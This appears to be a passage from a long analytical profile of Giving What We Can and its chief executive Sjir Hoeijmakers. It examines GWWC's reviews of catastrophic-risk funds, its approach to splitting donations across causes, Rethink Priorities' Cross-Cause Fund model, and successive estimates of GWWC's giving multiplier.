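GWWC had a large conflict of interest, which Townsend disclosed near the start of his report. GWWC had initiated the Longview fund, asked Longview to run it, and written its launch announcement and grant reports. It gave up the communications work partway through the review to reach a more impartial decision, according to Giving What We Can's *Emerging Challenges Fund*. GWWC and Longview were also projects of the same legal entity, Effective Ventures, as was EA Funds, according to EA Funds' *Allocations*.

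Townsend also criticised GWWC's own work. Longview's internal documents nearly always discussed the downsides of a grant, but the public reports that GWWC wrote for the fund left them out. He thought the Long-Term Future Fund was more even-handed in what it published.

A subtler problem is that Townsend counted the Longview fund's design in its favour. He wanted a default option that a wide range of donors could understand, and the fund fitted well because GWWC had pushed for one of that kind. He acknowledged this and still considered the fit a strength. The fit shows that the fund suited GWWC's purpose, but it is not evidence that the grants were good.

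Comparing more funds would have helped. Townsend knew of no clearly better option for donors, but GWWC had reviewed only these two funds. It hoped to look at Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund in 2024 but still has not done so. Two of the three outsiders who commented on Townsend's draft worked at Founders Pledge, so some of the scrutiny came from a competitor.

### Both funds close

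GWWC did not review either fund again in 2024 or 2025. It kept the equal split, and between October 2024 and July 2026 its Risks and Resilience Fund sent each of them about $619,000, £175,000 and €61,000.

In August 2026 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund decided to close it. In *Closing the LTFF*, the fund's outgoing lead explained that the managers had other work they thought more valuable, and that many of the grants they were most excited about created legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which houses the fund. EA Funds opened a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, with a full-time head. The new fund covers only AI, so it will support work on pandemics or nuclear weapons only where that work overlaps with AI. Its grants will typically be below $150,000.

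Longview Philanthropy's reason, given in *Emerging Challenges Fund*, was that a public fund across several causes takes sustained attention that Longview would rather give to major donors. It puts the total granted at more than $3.5 million, from over 2,000 donors.

The outgoing lead of the Long-Term Future Fund did not want to pass on its name, because its track record was "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement". Giving What We Can (GWWC) took a similar view in *Transformative AI Fund*. It says the 2023 finding does not carry over because the team and scope have changed, and it does not recommend the new fund yet. This is hard to reconcile with GWWC's decision in 2024 to keep the Animal Welfare Fund without a new review. If a fund's quality depends on the people running it, GWWC needs to check who they are more often than every three years.

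As a result, GWWC has no reviewed fund to recommend for catastrophic risks beyond the two that are closing. It approached eight evaluators in 2026 and only one, Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, was ready, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026). GWWC aimed to have a result by December but does not appear to have published one yet. It plans a wider set of reviews in early 2027, including one of the Transformative AI Fund.

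Until then, donations that GWWC received before October 2026 go to the final rounds of the two closing funds. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers are passing about a quarter of their remaining balance, roughly $1 million, to the Transformative AI Fund, so some of these donations may reach a fund that GWWC has not reviewed. GWWC may give part of the money it receives from October onward to the nuclear fund if the review goes well, and it will hold the rest until the 2027 reviews are finished. If those reviews produce nothing it can rely on, its researchers expect to choose recipients themselves after consulting experts.

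Giving What We Can still calls the Risks and Resilience Fund the best public option for donors who want their giving to follow the latest research on reducing these risks, but that depends on reviews it has yet to do. Someone who gives to the fund because of AI cannot know where the money will go, and it may sit unspent until the spring. Hoeijmakers' early work argued that waiting to learn more can be worthwhile, but waiting has a drawback here. EA Funds cites an estimate that the next 12 to 18 months will largely decide whether the field has enough organisations to use the money it expects from newly rich AI investors and employees.

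### Advising donors who haven't chosen a cause

GWWC looks for the best option it can justify within each cause, but does not say which cause is best. It tries to serve donors with different worldviews, meaning the moral and factual beliefs that lead people to one cause or another. A donor who puts people before animals and wants strong evidence will probably choose global health, while one who thinks animal suffering matters a great deal will choose animal welfare. Reducing catastrophic risk can appeal to donors who care about future generations, and to those who think a disaster in the next few decades is likely enough to threaten people alive now.

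Giving What We Can drew its three cause areas from the research of other organisations, including Open Philanthropy and the Global Priorities Institute. It thought its own researchers could add most by comparing options within a cause and leaving donors to choose between causes.

In late 2023, Giving What We Can (GWWC)'s default suggestion for donors who didn't want to choose between causes was an equal split between its three cause funds. Out of $1,200, each cause would get $400, and the $400 for catastrophic risks would be split equally between the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's fund. GWWC's *All Causes Bundle* now lets donors set their own percentages, with an equal split as one option.

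Even with an equal split, the amount each cause gets depends on how GWWC defines the causes. If $1,200 is split among three causes, each gets $400. If GWWC added climate change as a fourth, each would get $300, and catastrophic risks would lose a quarter of their money although nobody had learned anything new about them. If it treated AI, pandemics and nuclear war as three separate causes, they would together get $720 instead of $400.

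### Vasco Grilo's challenge

Vasco Grilo, a frequent commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, pressed Giving What We Can (GWWC) on this in its *AMA* (2023), a public question-and-answer session with its research team. He asked what GWWC would tell someone with $1 million who had no preferred cause and wanted to defer to it completely. He also asked whether GWWC was confident that the Animal Welfare Fund was less than ten times as cost-effective as GiveWell's Top Charities Fund. If GWWC was not confident, he asked, would it still recommend GiveWell's fund, and would it tell donors what it really thought?

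Townsend replied that GWWC would probably suggest the equal split. He was not confident that the ratio was below ten, because it depends on how much animals count compared with people. GWWC would keep recommending GiveWell's fund as long as it could find a sufficiently plausible worldview on which that fund was the best option it knew of.

Of the $1,200 above, $800 is split equally between health and animals. If a dollar for health does one unit of good and a dollar for animals does ten, the split produces 4,400 units, while giving all $800 to animals would produce 8,000. If animals count for nothing, the split produces 400 units, while giving all $800 to health would produce 800. By splitting, the donor loses about half the possible good in either case, but never all of it.

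A donor maximising expected value would choose differently. If they saw a 20% chance that a dollar for animals does ten times as much good as a dollar for health, and an 80% chance that it does none, they would expect it to do twice as much good on average. They would give everything to animals despite thinking that this will probably achieve nothing. Many people find that hard to accept, and some philosophers doubt that value can be compared across moral views in this way. Townsend said GWWC's approach was very similar to Open Philanthropy's "worldview diversification", which spreads money across plausible views. He conceded that an equal split was not the best way to do this. A better portfolio would allow trades between the views, for example by giving animals more in a year with unusually good animal grants and giving the other causes more later.

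Grilo had also raised the "meat-eater problem", the possibility that saving human lives does net harm because the people saved will eat farmed animals. Townsend said GWWC had not considered this in its review of GiveWell and might do so next time. He thought it was one of the strongest criticisms of giving to global health, but GWWC was not confident enough in the argument to stop supporting such work.

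He then admitted that his answer begged the question, since Grilo was asking who decides what counts as plausible. He wrote that this was "a subjective judgement formed by the research team", informed by other organisations' work, and that GWWC did not have a strong justification for it. The team did have some criteria: a worldview should focus on outcomes, be impartial to some degree and rely on evidence and reason. These rule out giving only to one's home town, for example, but they don't help anyone choose among GWWC's three causes.

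Between 2020 and 2022, people who had taken GWWC's pledge gave about nine times as much to improving human lives as to helping animals. In a follow-up, Grilo worried that this would make GWWC reluctant to favour animals even if the argument for doing so became much stronger. Townsend agreed that this was a risk to watch and said GWWC would be willing to reach difficult conclusions about causes if it could justify them. GWWC has not published such a comparison since.

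Townsend also said he would probably give 100% of his own donations to the Risks and Resilience Fund. He offered this as an example of why two researchers should be reluctant to turn their personal worldviews into recommendations for everyone.

### What Hoeijmakers thinks

Grilo addressed his questions to the whole team, but Hoeijmakers did not give his own view in the exchange. He does not appear to have published a personal ranking of the three causes or an estimate of the risk from AI. His work on the Patient Philanthropy Fund suggests that he takes longtermism seriously, but it doesn't show how he would divide his own money.

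The clearest hint of his preferences is a forum comment about the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects that build the effective altruism community. The fund had announced that it would support effective altruism as a set of principles, not as a route into any one cause. Hoeijmakers strongly agreed that too few funders did this and said he would "seriously consider" becoming a donor. He may be more confident in the method of comparing causes than in any particular answer, though one comment is weak evidence for that.

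### Rethink Priorities' alternative

In May 2026 the research organisation Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which chooses between causes, a decision GWWC leaves to donors. The fund pools donations and uses a model to divide them among funds in all three areas. Rethink Priorities estimated that only 2% of the effort effective altruists put into setting priorities in 2025 went into comparing options across causes. It argued that donors pay for particular projects, not for causes, and that projects within a cause vary so much that it makes little sense to fix each cause's share first.

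The model converts every fund's results into years of healthy human life, or the equivalent in income or reduced animal suffering. For each fund, researchers estimate the impact in six periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years away, and under eight attitudes to risk. They then score the fund under 14 worldviews, which differ in the value placed on animals and the future and in how much risk is acceptable. If a worldview includes a 20% chance of a near-term AI catastrophe, they also cut the score of every fund that does not work on AI risk by 20%. Finally, the model weights the worldviews by how likely the researchers think each is to be right and combines them using several methods. It also accounts for each fund achieving less per dollar as it receives more money.

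A fund's basic score is a sum over the six periods:

score = sum of (impact in each period × weight on that period)

A commenter, Clara, asked whether this made the results very sensitive to the weight on the last period. Rethink Priorities said it could. As a made-up example, suppose a grant to reduce extinction risk is worth 10 life-years this century and a million after 500 years. It scores 10 if the far future gets no weight, and 1,010 if it gets a weight of one in a thousand. Rethink Priorities limits the effect by including some worldviews that put no weight on the far future, so the final split depends heavily on how much credence its researchers give those worldviews.

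Rethink Priorities offers a short quiz, the Donor Compass, that lets donors run the model with their own values. Grilo also pointed out that the lowest nonzero value the quiz offered for a shrimp's welfare was 0.1% of a human's. Someone who weighted animals by their number of neurons would choose a figure about a thousand times lower. Rethink Priorities replied that the quiz was a simplification and that people with detailed views should use the advanced version.

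He also questioned the estimates themselves after the fund's first distribution, of more than $700,000. The model is supposed to use the value of the next dollar, but its figure for cage-free hen campaigns drew on an Animal Charity Evaluators estimate of what The Humane League had achieved with all its spending on that work, about 11 hens helped per dollar. The model averaged this with the league's own figures, which the researcher Laura Duffy had raised to correct for conservative assumptions and then cut by 70% as "a rough guess" at the difference between past and future spending. In the comments on Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*, Duffy agreed that marginal estimates were what mattered and said these were the best available for a first version. GWWC had made much the same complaint about Animal Charity Evaluators' own recommendations.

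Rethink Priorities also has conflicts of interest. It has received grants from Longview, the Animal Welfare Fund and the Navigation Fund, each of which is in the model or runs funds that are. It has also done paid research for GiveWell. It discloses this and says it makes its own estimates.

Unlike an equal split, its approach lets a critic find the assumption they disagree with and see how much it matters. Grilo could dispute a figure for shrimps or hens, whereas he could only ask GWWC who had decided what was plausible. But the approach still faces the difficulty that stopped GWWC from ranking its two risk funds. Rethink Priorities is less confident in how it divides money among AI, nuclear and pandemic funds than in the rest of its allocation, because that division depends on very uncertain guesses about how likely each risk is to cause an existential catastrophe.

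## GWWC's own impact and Hoeijmakers as chief executive

GWWC asks evaluators what an extra dollar would achieve, and it has tried to ask a similar question about itself. It estimates its giving multiplier, the number of dollars it causes to reach highly effective charities for each dollar spent on GWWC. In *Understanding and improving our impact is core to our work*, GWWC says that if the multiplier were below 1x, its funders could do more good by giving to those charities directly.

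The first estimate of GWWC's multiplier was 30x, for 2020–2022. Hoeijmakers, then director of research, produced it with Townsend. Whitfield wrote the next two evaluations, which put the multiplier at 6x for 2023–2024 and 7x for 2025. More than half of the fall seems to be real, and the rest comes from changes in method.

### The first estimate

For Giving What We Can's *2020–2022 impact evaluation* (2023), the team valued pledges in two ways. The first began with the donations that pledgers recorded in those three years. Without three large donors who said GWWC had not influenced them, the total was $96.4 million. The team then made three adjustments, which appear in Giving What We Can's working sheet:

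$96.4 million × 1.27 × 0.81 × 0.26 = about $26 million

The 1.27 accounts for donations that people made but did not record. The 0.81 is the share of the money that went to charities the team was fairly confident were highly effective. A dollar to the best of these charities counted the same as a dollar to one that barely qualified. The 0.26 is the share that would not have been given without GWWC, which the team estimated mainly by surveying pledgers.

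The second method estimated what new pledgers would give over their lifetimes. The average pledger recorded $4,132 a year, or about $1,100 after the same three adjustments. The team assumed 33 years of giving and discounted later years by 3.5% a year, which made the total worth about 20 years of undiscounted giving. That comes to roughly $22,000 per pledge, or $81 million for 3,731 new pledges. The team made no separate deduction for people who stop giving, because average recorded donations had risen with the age of a pledge. Those who stayed gave enough extra to make up for those who left.

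The two methods overlap, since a gift made in 2022 by someone who pledged in 2021 counts in both, so the team took a weighted average instead of adding them. It also subtracted what GWWC's staff might have earned and donated in other jobs.

| 2020–2022, in millions of dollars | Best guess | Conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Pledgers' donations in the period (weight 2/3) | 25.7 | 10.5 |
| Lifetime donations from new pledges (weight 1/3) | 82.5 | 34.2 |
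| Weighted average of the two | 44.6 | 18.4 |
| Donations from people without a pledge | 19.4 | 5.5 |
| Donations staff could have made in other jobs | −2.1 | −4.2 |
| **Net value** | **61.9** | **19.7** |
| GWWC's costs | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| **Multiplier** | **30x** | **9x** |

The multiplier depends heavily on the weights. Counting only pledgers' actual donations would give about 20x, and counting only lifetime donations would give about 48x. The conservative column uses cautious values for many inputs, including a counterfactual share of 20%. The team thought it very unlikely that all of these values would be right, and concluded that the multiplier "robustly exceeds 9x".

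Less than 1% of donors accounted for half of all recorded donations, so one large donor's survey answer can affect the result more than hundreds of others. Vasco Grilo, who later questioned GWWC about causes, made his own estimate for the same period in *My impact assessment of Giving What We Can*. He got 49x using GWWC's discount rate and measure of effectiveness, and 12x using his own assumptions and counting only donations meant to improve the long-term future.

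### Why it fell to 6x

By the time of the second evaluation, GWWC was spending far more and recruiting fewer people. *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025) estimated that pledges had produced $20.4 million and other donations $7.0 million. Subtracting $3.9 million for what staff would otherwise have done leaves $23.5 million, about 6 times GWWC's costs, which were also $3.9 million.

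Annual costs had risen from about $760,000 to $2.0 million, partly because GWWC paid to separate from its parent organisation, Effective Ventures. The multiplier would have been about 17x at the old level of spending. New pledges fell from around 1,200 a year to 700. Whitfield attributed this partly to slower growth in effective altruism as a whole and partly to GWWC making pledges its main focus only in early 2024.

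He also made two important changes to the method. A survey of the largest donors without a pledge found little sign that GWWC affected how much they gave, so he left out anyone who gave more than $140,000 in a year. That roughly halved the value of non-pledge donations. More years of data also showed that average donations per pledger fell over time, which cut the value of a new pledge by about 35%, to $15,000.

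Whitfield wrote that some of these changes should also apply to 2020–2022, and would have a "small but noticeable" effect on the old multiplier. The effect looks larger than that, because cutting the lifetime figure in the table by 35% and halving the non-pledge figure lowers the multiplier from 30x to about 20x. The conservative estimate for 2023–2024 was 0.9x, and Whitfield accepted that GWWC could no longer claim a strongly positive result across all reasonable scenarios.

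Only about 30% of pledgers were recording donations five years after they pledged. GWWC does not require them to record anything, but when it surveyed those who don't, it found no meaningful sign that most of them were giving. In the comments on GWWC's forum summary of the evaluation, Grilo argued that its website was somewhat misleading when it gave the size of its giving community as 10,957, the number of people who had pledged, because many readers would assume that almost all of them were keeping their pledge. Whitfield disagreed because the site only stated how many people had pledged, and said GWWC had no reliable estimate of how many were keeping their pledge. Grilo's argument is stronger, because an organisation that asks charities for evidence of results shouldn't leave readers to guess how many of its own members still give.

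Grilo did not think the second evaluation was too generous overall. In *Giving multiplier of Giving What We Can*, he modelled future donations differently and got a multiplier between 8x and 9x.

The newest evaluation covers 2025, Hoeijmakers' first full year as chief executive. Whitfield (2026), in *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation (executive summary)*, estimated that GWWC caused $16 million in donations at a cost of $2.3 million. New 10% Pledges grew by 24%. Pledgers were leaving faster than he had thought, but those who stayed gave more over time, so he still valued a pledge at about $15,000. He more than doubled his estimate of the value of a Trial Pledge, a smaller, temporary commitment, to $5,000, because people who start with one and then take the 10% Pledge are much more likely to keep giving.

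### What another dollar would do

All these figures are averages, calculated by dividing total benefits by total costs. A donor deciding whether to fund GWWC needs the marginal return, which GWWC has always said is probably lower but has never formally estimated. The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH), which studies causes and makes grants, tried to estimate it for 2025. Tan (2024), in *GWWC's Giving Multiplier*, estimated about 13x, and CEARCH's updated spreadsheet, *GWWC Cost-Effectiveness*, now shows 10x.

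CEARCH valued a pledge at only about $8,700. It expected a pledger's giving to be worth 8.4 years after discounting, compared with about 20 in GWWC's first model, and it measured effectiveness against GiveWell's top charities. It was more generous about GWWC's influence, crediting it with 45% of donations, and it added a third for unreported giving.

CEARCH then assumed that the first tenth of GWWC's budget produces 10 units of benefit, the next tenth 9, and so on down to 1, for a total of 55. If other funders reliably cover 70% of the budget, a new donor pays for the last three tenths, which produce 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 units. Those three tenths provide 11% of the benefit for 30% of the cost, so each dollar spent on them does a little over a third as much good as an average one. Tan called the schedule "definitely not scientific" but was reassured that it roughly matched Hoeijmakers' own guess.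 CEARCH, an outside evaluator, therefore checked one of its most important inputs against the opinion of the organisation it was evaluating.

The cost figure is a bigger problem. CEARCH based its 2025 estimate on GWWC's annual spending from 2020–2022, about $700,000. Its forecast of 1,095 new pledges was close to the actual number, but GWWC spent $2.3 million. Using that figure in the spreadsheet and changing nothing else reduces 10x to about 3x.

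The uncertainty is large in any case. Tan reported a crude range from 0x to 100x. A commenter, NunoSempere, built a quick simulation, got 0.2x to 30x, and thought the key question was how much people would have given anyway. Another commenter, Arepo, asked when the money would arrive, since people who expect AI to transform the world soon may care only about the next few years. Under GWWC's original assumption of level giving, less than a quarter of a pledge's discounted value comes in the first five years.

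Grilo used CEARCH's figures to argue that GWWC's marginal multiplier in 2023–2024 was only about 1x. This seems to be a mistake, because he counted only the benefits of the last 30% of the budget but the cost of all of it. Applying CEARCH's schedule properly to the 6x average gives about 2x. Whitfield expected the true figure to be much closer to the average, because new money mostly pays for recruiting pledgers, while the average includes fixed costs such as the donation platform.

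GWWC wants new recruiting activities to have a multiplier of at least 5x. Grilo objected that it should keep expanding until the last dollar spent brings in about one dollar, because stopping at 5x leaves good opportunities unused. Whitfield replied in September 2026 that the multiplier treats all effective charities as equal, so it is lower for a donor with any particular worldview. This is a good reason for caution. Slightly under 10% of recorded donations in 2020–2022 went to animal welfare. If that share still holds, a donor who thinks only animal charities do much good should read 7x as less than 0.7x, and would do better to give to those charities directly.

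### An exaggerated claim

GWWC has not always been this careful in its publicity. In *5 things you've got wrong about the Giving What We Can Pledge*, Alana HF (May 2024) argued that people who already gave 10% should still sign the pledge. She wrote that their impact would double if one friend followed their example and triple if two did.

Commenters objected that the friend might have given anyway and deserves credit for their own donations. If everyone who influenced a gift claims all of it, the claims add up to more than the gift. In its evaluation, GWWC had credited itself with only about a quarter of what its pledgers gave, for much the same reason.

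Hoeijmakers apologised and agreed that the post did not meet GWWC's standards. His research team usually checked public claims about impact, but had missed this one partly because a post about misconceptions didn't look like research. He promised to tighten the process. Alana HF first defended the phrase as a rough approximation, then removed it and apologised for the imprecise language.

### Why he wants giving to be normal

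Hoeijmakers made his case for the pledge in *Four claims about the role of effective giving in the EA community* (June 2023). He wrote that giving at least 10% should be normal among effective altruists. In a 2020 survey, only 20% of those who answered the question said they had given that much the year before. He argued that money can do a great deal of good and that most people can give without compromising a useful career.

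But he did not want to require it, because people can also contribute time or expertise, and a requirement would shut out those without much money. He also thought giving 10% should be enough for someone to feel fully part of the community, whatever their job. In his experience, many effective altruists believed that changing career nearly always does more good than donating. He called this an open question, and noted that a few career changes could produce most of the community's impact even if donating were the best option for most of its members. He also thought people should be able to give effectively without joining effective altruism.

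One reader couldn't tell who would disagree with any of this. Another replied that few people would, but that many behaved as if they did. The main dispute was over the 10% figure. Jack Lewars said giving that much wasn't feasible for the median American in their twenties, and that it seemed feasible in effective altruism only because the movement attracts people with unusual financial security. NickLaing thought most people could manage it on a median wage of about $45,000. Joseph Lemien answered that this wage leaves about $35,000 after tax, less than one estimate of the cost of living for a single adult in most major American cities. Jason thought that cost-of-living estimate was too high.

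This objection doesn't refute Hoeijmakers' claim, which was about current effective altruists and made exceptions for people who would struggle. It matters more for GWWC's later plans. GWWC's staff told CEARCH that they would soon run out of effective altruists to recruit and needed new audiences, who will on average have less money to spare.

Hoeijmakers gave further reasons in memos for the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of people who lead effective altruist organisations, in 2023 and 2024. The movement depended heavily on Open Philanthropy and GiveWell for funding, and the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major donor, had shown the danger of relying on a few sources. Giving is also an easy way for newcomers to get involved. And because donors can keep comparing causes throughout their lives, he thought they could help the movement keep its principles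 if AI took up most of its attention.

In *Thoughts on earning to give (MCF 2024 memo)*, Hoeijmakers (2024) also tentatively supported earning to give, which means choosing a job in order to donate much of the income. He thought most effective altruists underrated it because they had overreacted to earlier mistakes and to FTX. He proposed reserving the term for people who give at least 20% of their income, and typically more than half, while working in a job that does no harm. In 2023, 121 of the roughly 2,400 pledgers who reported an income gave more than half of it.

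Hoeijmakers wanted to drop an older condition from the definition of earning to give, which was that the job pay more than the person would otherwise have earned. Imma, a commenter, disagreed because she thought the whole point was choosing paid work over something else. She seems right, since Hoeijmakers wanted to present earning to give as an explicit career decision. Another commenter pointed out that 10% of $500,000 is more than 90% of $50,000, so a definition based on percentages can favor sacrifice over results. GWWC had no significant plans to promote earning to give.

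### Chief executive

Hoeijmakers served as acting and then interim chief executive during 2024. Kozak, Wilks and colleagues report in *Announcing Sjir Hoeijmakers as the new CEO of Giving What We Can* that GWWC's boards voted unanimously that November to give him the job permanently, after a search that ended with interviews of five candidates. In September 2024, James Snowden of Open Philanthropy wrote that his organization was providing around 70% of GWWC's funding and expected to reduce that share substantially.

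Under Hoeijmakers, GWWC's long-term goal is a million pledgers giving more than $3 billion a year to highly effective charities. GWWC removed a target date from its strategy after advice that such goals work better without one. When a reader pressed him, Hoeijmakers guessed it would take 10 to 15 years.

GWWC also dropped several side projects to concentrate on the pledge. Hoeijmakers estimated that they had taken up a few percent of its resources, enough to be a distraction but not overwhelming. He said GWWC was growing but still needed to focus.

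GWWC passed 10,000 pledgers in 2025. In an interview that November, Greenberg (2025), in *Can you do 100x more good?*, introduced Hoeijmakers as someone who gives about half of his income. Hoeijmakers asked much less of listeners, suggesting that they divide their money among three buckets, for themselves, for causes they feel strongly about, and for the charities with the best evidence. He said that just starting to use the third would be a large improvement.

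His record so far is encouraging but short. New pledges rose from about 600 in 2023 to 900 in 2024 and roughly 1,100 in 2025. The recovery began before his permanent appointment, and the 2025 total was still slightly below the annual average for 2020–2022. GWWC's total costs per new pledge were about $600 in 2020–2022, $2,900 in 2023–2024 and $2,100 in 2025. Even if new pledges kept growing by 24% a year, GWWC would have only about 150,000 pledgers after 15 years, before subtracting anyone who leaves. To reach a million in that time, new pledges would have to grow by around 46% every year.

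By 2024, more than 1,000 pledgers had said the podcaster Sam Harris referred them, which Hoeijmakers called GWWC's largest win in recent years. GWWC is spending more in 2026 to find methods it can repeat. Whitfield warned that some results may take more than a year to appear, so the next multiplier could fall even if the plan is working.
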